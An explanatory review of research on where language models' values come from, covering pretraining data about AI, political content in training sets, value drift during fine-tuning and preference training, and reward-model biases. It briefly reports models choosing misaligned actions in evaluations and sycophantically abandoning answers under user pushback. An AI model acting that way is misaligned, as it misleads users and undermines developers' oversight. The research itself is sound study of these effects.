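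All four models then went through the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The differences in pretraining text still affected their behavior afterward. When a prompt also told them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one pretrained on additional good examples.

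But after post-training, the model pretrained on extra examples of bad behaviour was less misaligned than the one pretrained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. If so, we can't predict a text's effect on the released model just from what it describes.

The comparison between ordinary and filtered text comes closest to showing what a model picks up without anyone intending it, since people didn't write ordinary web pages about AI to shape a model's conduct. The post-training data mostly concerned misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, so training aimed at power-seeking or deception might have removed more of the differences. The researchers trained only one model of each kind, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

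### Political opinions in the training data

For political values, the evidence is broader but less conclusive about causes. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues audited about 1.4 million documents used to train three families of open models in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025), using language models to classify each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. The pretraining data had 1.7 to 2.6 times as many left-leaning documents as right-leaning ones, and two post-training datasets had 6.3 and 4.5 times as many. The true ratios may be higher, because the classifier found 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones in a test on news articles.

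The researchers also compared the documents' positions on eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare, with the models' answers to 239 statements from European voting guides. The correlation averaged 0.88. For the OLMo 3 base model, it was already above 0.9 and rose only to 0.96 after the first stage of post-training.

Each of these correlations is based on eight issues. The pretraining datasets were also closely correlated with one another (0.96 on average), so a model would probably match a dataset it wasn't trained on almost as well as its own. The audit shows that the data and the models have similar leanings, but only retraining on different data could show that one causes the other.

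Earlier work by David Rozado seems to point to post-training instead. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) summarizes it as finding that most chatbots lean left while their base models are comparatively neutral. The two results are compatible, because base models often answer inconsistently. If a base model supports a policy in 60% of its answers and the chatbot built on it does so in 95%, their scores on a scale from −1 to 1 are 0.2 and 0.9. The base model looks almost neutral but leans the same way, and its scores across issues can correlate strongly with the chatbot's even if they are all small.

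Post-training can weaken some associations and strengthen others. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) reports how favourably models write about religious groups compared with Christianity. It covers five models both before and after post-training. In all five, text about Islam was at first slightly less favourable than text about Christianity, and post-training reduced or reversed the gap. The gap for atheism was much larger, and it grew in all five. Developers may have worked harder to prevent prejudice against Muslims. The measure may also treat words such as "denies" and "rejects" as unfavourable when writers need them to explain what atheism is.

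### How values change during post-training

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) followed Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models through post-training. At regular intervals, the models answered 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and GPT-4o classified the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed.

The largest changes came early in *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. When the smallest Llama model was fine-tuned on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, the probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38, mostly in the first tenth of training. With Alpaca, a set of machine-written tasks, that probability hardly changed, but the probability of a supportive answer rose by 0.15. Both shifts were toward the majority stance in the data. Of the relevant examples, 72% in WildChat were neutral and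 67% in Alpaca were supportive.

Developers use both datasets mainly to teach models to follow instructions, so these opinions were probably as unplanned as those models pick up from web pages. Because they come from post-training rather than pretraining, they show that post-training can also instil values nobody chose.

Bhatia and colleagues report that the next stage, training on preferences between pairs of answers, caused "minimal to no" further drift. That fits the results on abortion, where support rose by 0.05 to 0.11 depending on the method. But on climate change, one method raised support by 0.27, more than Alpaca had raised support for immigration. The preferred and rejected answers in standard datasets differ mostly in style. When the researchers created pairs whose answers took opposite sides, one common method, *direct preference optimization* (DPO), raised support for immigration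 by 0.53.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, controlled the mixture of opinions more precisely. They took survey questions on which the majorities of two American groups disagree, such as Democrats and Republicans, and varied the share of training examples that gave each group's answer. They scored a model by

agreement with group 1 = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)

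where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of questions on which it gives each group's majority answer. If a model gives the Democratic answer to 120 questions and the Republican answer to 40, its agreement with Democrats is 0.75. If only 60% of its training examples were Democratic, training has amplified the imbalance by 0.15.

When they answered directly, all the models amplified the imbalance on questions covered in training. Reasoning before answering reduced the effect. The models also shifted on questions that training had not covered, but by less.

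The researchers then tried to undo these preferences. More supervised fine-tuning, on a roughly balanced mixture, brought every model back to equal agreement, even those that had started at 0.00 or 0.99. With DPO, a balanced mixture left models close to where they had started, and the most extreme ones needed a clear majority of opposing examples. These experiments removed values that earlier fine-tuning had instilled, which may be easier than removing values learned from trillions of words.

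### Does post-training replace values or cover them?

Some researchers hold that pretraining sets a model's values and post-training only hides them. Others hold that post-training largely determines what a released model expresses. Different base models given identical post-training should still differ if the first group is right and converge if the second is. The second view also implies that models with the same base should diverge after different post-training.

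*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compares reward models built on different base models. Reward models learn from human preferences to score a chatbot's answers during later training. For a prompt requesting the greatest thing ever in one word, a reward model based on Google's Gemma scored variations of "love" highest. One based on Llama scored "freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preferences. Across ten reward models and 27 positive prompts, those based on Llama ranked words about ability and success higher, while those based on Gemma ranked words about relationships higher. The pattern reversed with 27 negative prompts, such as requests for the worst thing ever. The Llama and Gemma base models differed in the same way.

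When the researchers trained new reward models on identical data, the gap narrowed for about the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. Removing most of it took roughly 100,000 preference pairs, and even then Qwen still differed from the other two families. This is strong evidence that a starting model's values can outlast later training, but weaker evidence about the effect of pretraining text, because the new reward models started from versions that had already had some post-training and nobody has traced the preference for "love" or "freedom" to particular documents.

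The second comparison supports the view that later training has a large effect. The same base model expressed different opinions depending on whether it was fine-tuned on WildChat or Alpaca. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) examines which answers models abandon when a user pushes back. A model's checkpoint after preference training predicted most of the released model's pattern. A differently trained model from the same base predicted far less, and the base itself predicted least. The base predicted the pattern better for some models that skipped supervised fine-tuning, which again suggests that supervised fine-tuning changes a great deal.

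A formula that Christian and colleagues use helps explain how both sets of results can be true. In its ideal form, training with a reward model changes the odds between two answers, a and b, as follows:

new odds = old odds × exp(β × [reward(a) − reward(b)])

Here β sets how strongly the rewards count. Suppose a model outputs "love" four times as often as "freedom". If both answers earn the same reward, the last factor is 1 and the odds stay at four to one. Changing the odds to one to four would take a factor of 1/16. Preference training therefore leaves the model's existing values in place wherever the rewards are equal, as they largely are when two answers differ only in style. The reward model may also have inherited a bias toward one answer, in which case the rewards differ even if the human raters had no preference.

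Supervised fine-tuning has no such term for the old odds. It makes the example answers more probable, so it can directly overwrite a value on the subjects it covers. Silent imports should therefore be most common on subjects that post-training doesn't reach. The prejudice against African American English fits this prediction, since training on human feedback improved models' descriptions of African Americans as a named group but hardly changed their inferences from the dialect. However, opinions also shifted on questions that the fine-tuning examples left out, so the boundary is not sharp.

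*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a related proposal that a model learns many personas in pretraining and that post-training selects and refines one of them as the assistant. On this view, pretraining limits which personas are available, but two chatbots with the same base model can still express very different values.

### Filtering, rebalancing and documenting the text

Filtering out discussion of AI lowered the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 31%, and average scores on seven tests of general ability fell by only about one point. But those tests don't measure knowledge of societies, which filtering could reduce more. A filter that removed every post excusing a bribe would also remove evidence of how common bribery is, what people call it and why they pay. The resulting model might excuse bribes less often but also be worse at recognizing them. Tice and colleagues cite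 work in which careful filtering kept models from learning about the targeted subjects. Filters can also remove some communities' writing much more often than others', as the banned-word filter did with African American English.

There is less evidence that rebalancing the languages in the training data helps. Adding text in a language has made models only slightly more accurate about some of its speakers' countries, and less accurate about others. Czolgowski and Iyasele compared models from the United States, Poland and China with survey answers from the three countries, and none matched its home country best. The Chinese model did worst on Chinese respondents, though it was also by far the smallest. More text from a country with a controlled press could also make a model better at repeating the government's views than the public's.

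Correcting a model for particular groups has a similar problem. Czolgowski and Iyasele trained the Polish model on survey answers from the five groups it had represented worst. Its average error fell by 16.8%, and it represented all five groups better. But the groups it represented worst were then older Chinese people rather than older Americans.

Documentation can warn developers before training, though it doesn't change the model. Sun, Conmy and Engels found in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* that safety-related values in an OLMo 3 model rose during supervised fine-tuning and fell during preference training. They predicted the changes in preference training fairly well from the dataset alone (rank correlation 0.74). Such checks require access to the data, and of the three model families in the political audit, only OLMo 3 had public data for every stage the researchers wanted to compare.

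Documentation also has to cover data that other models produce. Liu and colleagues trained small models on the output of larger ones that had acquired political preferences. The small models picked up those preferences even though the training data contained no explicit opinion questions, so a developer could read every example and still miss a value that the model would learn from the data.

### Testing base models and setting values openly

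Testing a base model before post-training can help show where a value comes from. Base models may also be a better record of people. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) reports that they match human behaviour in psychological experiments better than post-trained models do, and that the gap has widened in newer generations. But base models follow instructions poorly, so a weak or inconsistent answer may reflect confusion about the task. Many companies also don't release their base models.

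Developers can instead state the values they want and train for them. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing the models' intended values, after pretraining and before fine-tuning. Two models with identical fine-tuning could then adopt different values, depending on those documents. Developers need not repeat pretraining from scratch. When Tice and colleagues added their good examples only in the last 1% of base-model training, the misalignment rate after post-training was 15.2%, compared with 13.2% when they added them throughout. Scores on tests of general ability fell by two to four points.

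Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, can also lead it to apply chosen values beyond the training examples. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. They report improvements on dozens of tests, including in areas outside the training scenarios, and that the gains persisted under adversarial pressure.

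Setting values this way doesn't require removing anything from the pretraining text, so a model could still learn from it how common bribery is. But training a model to disapprove of bribery might also make it underestimate how many people pay bribes. Developers could test this by having the model predict survey results for several countries before and after the training and checking whether its errors grow.
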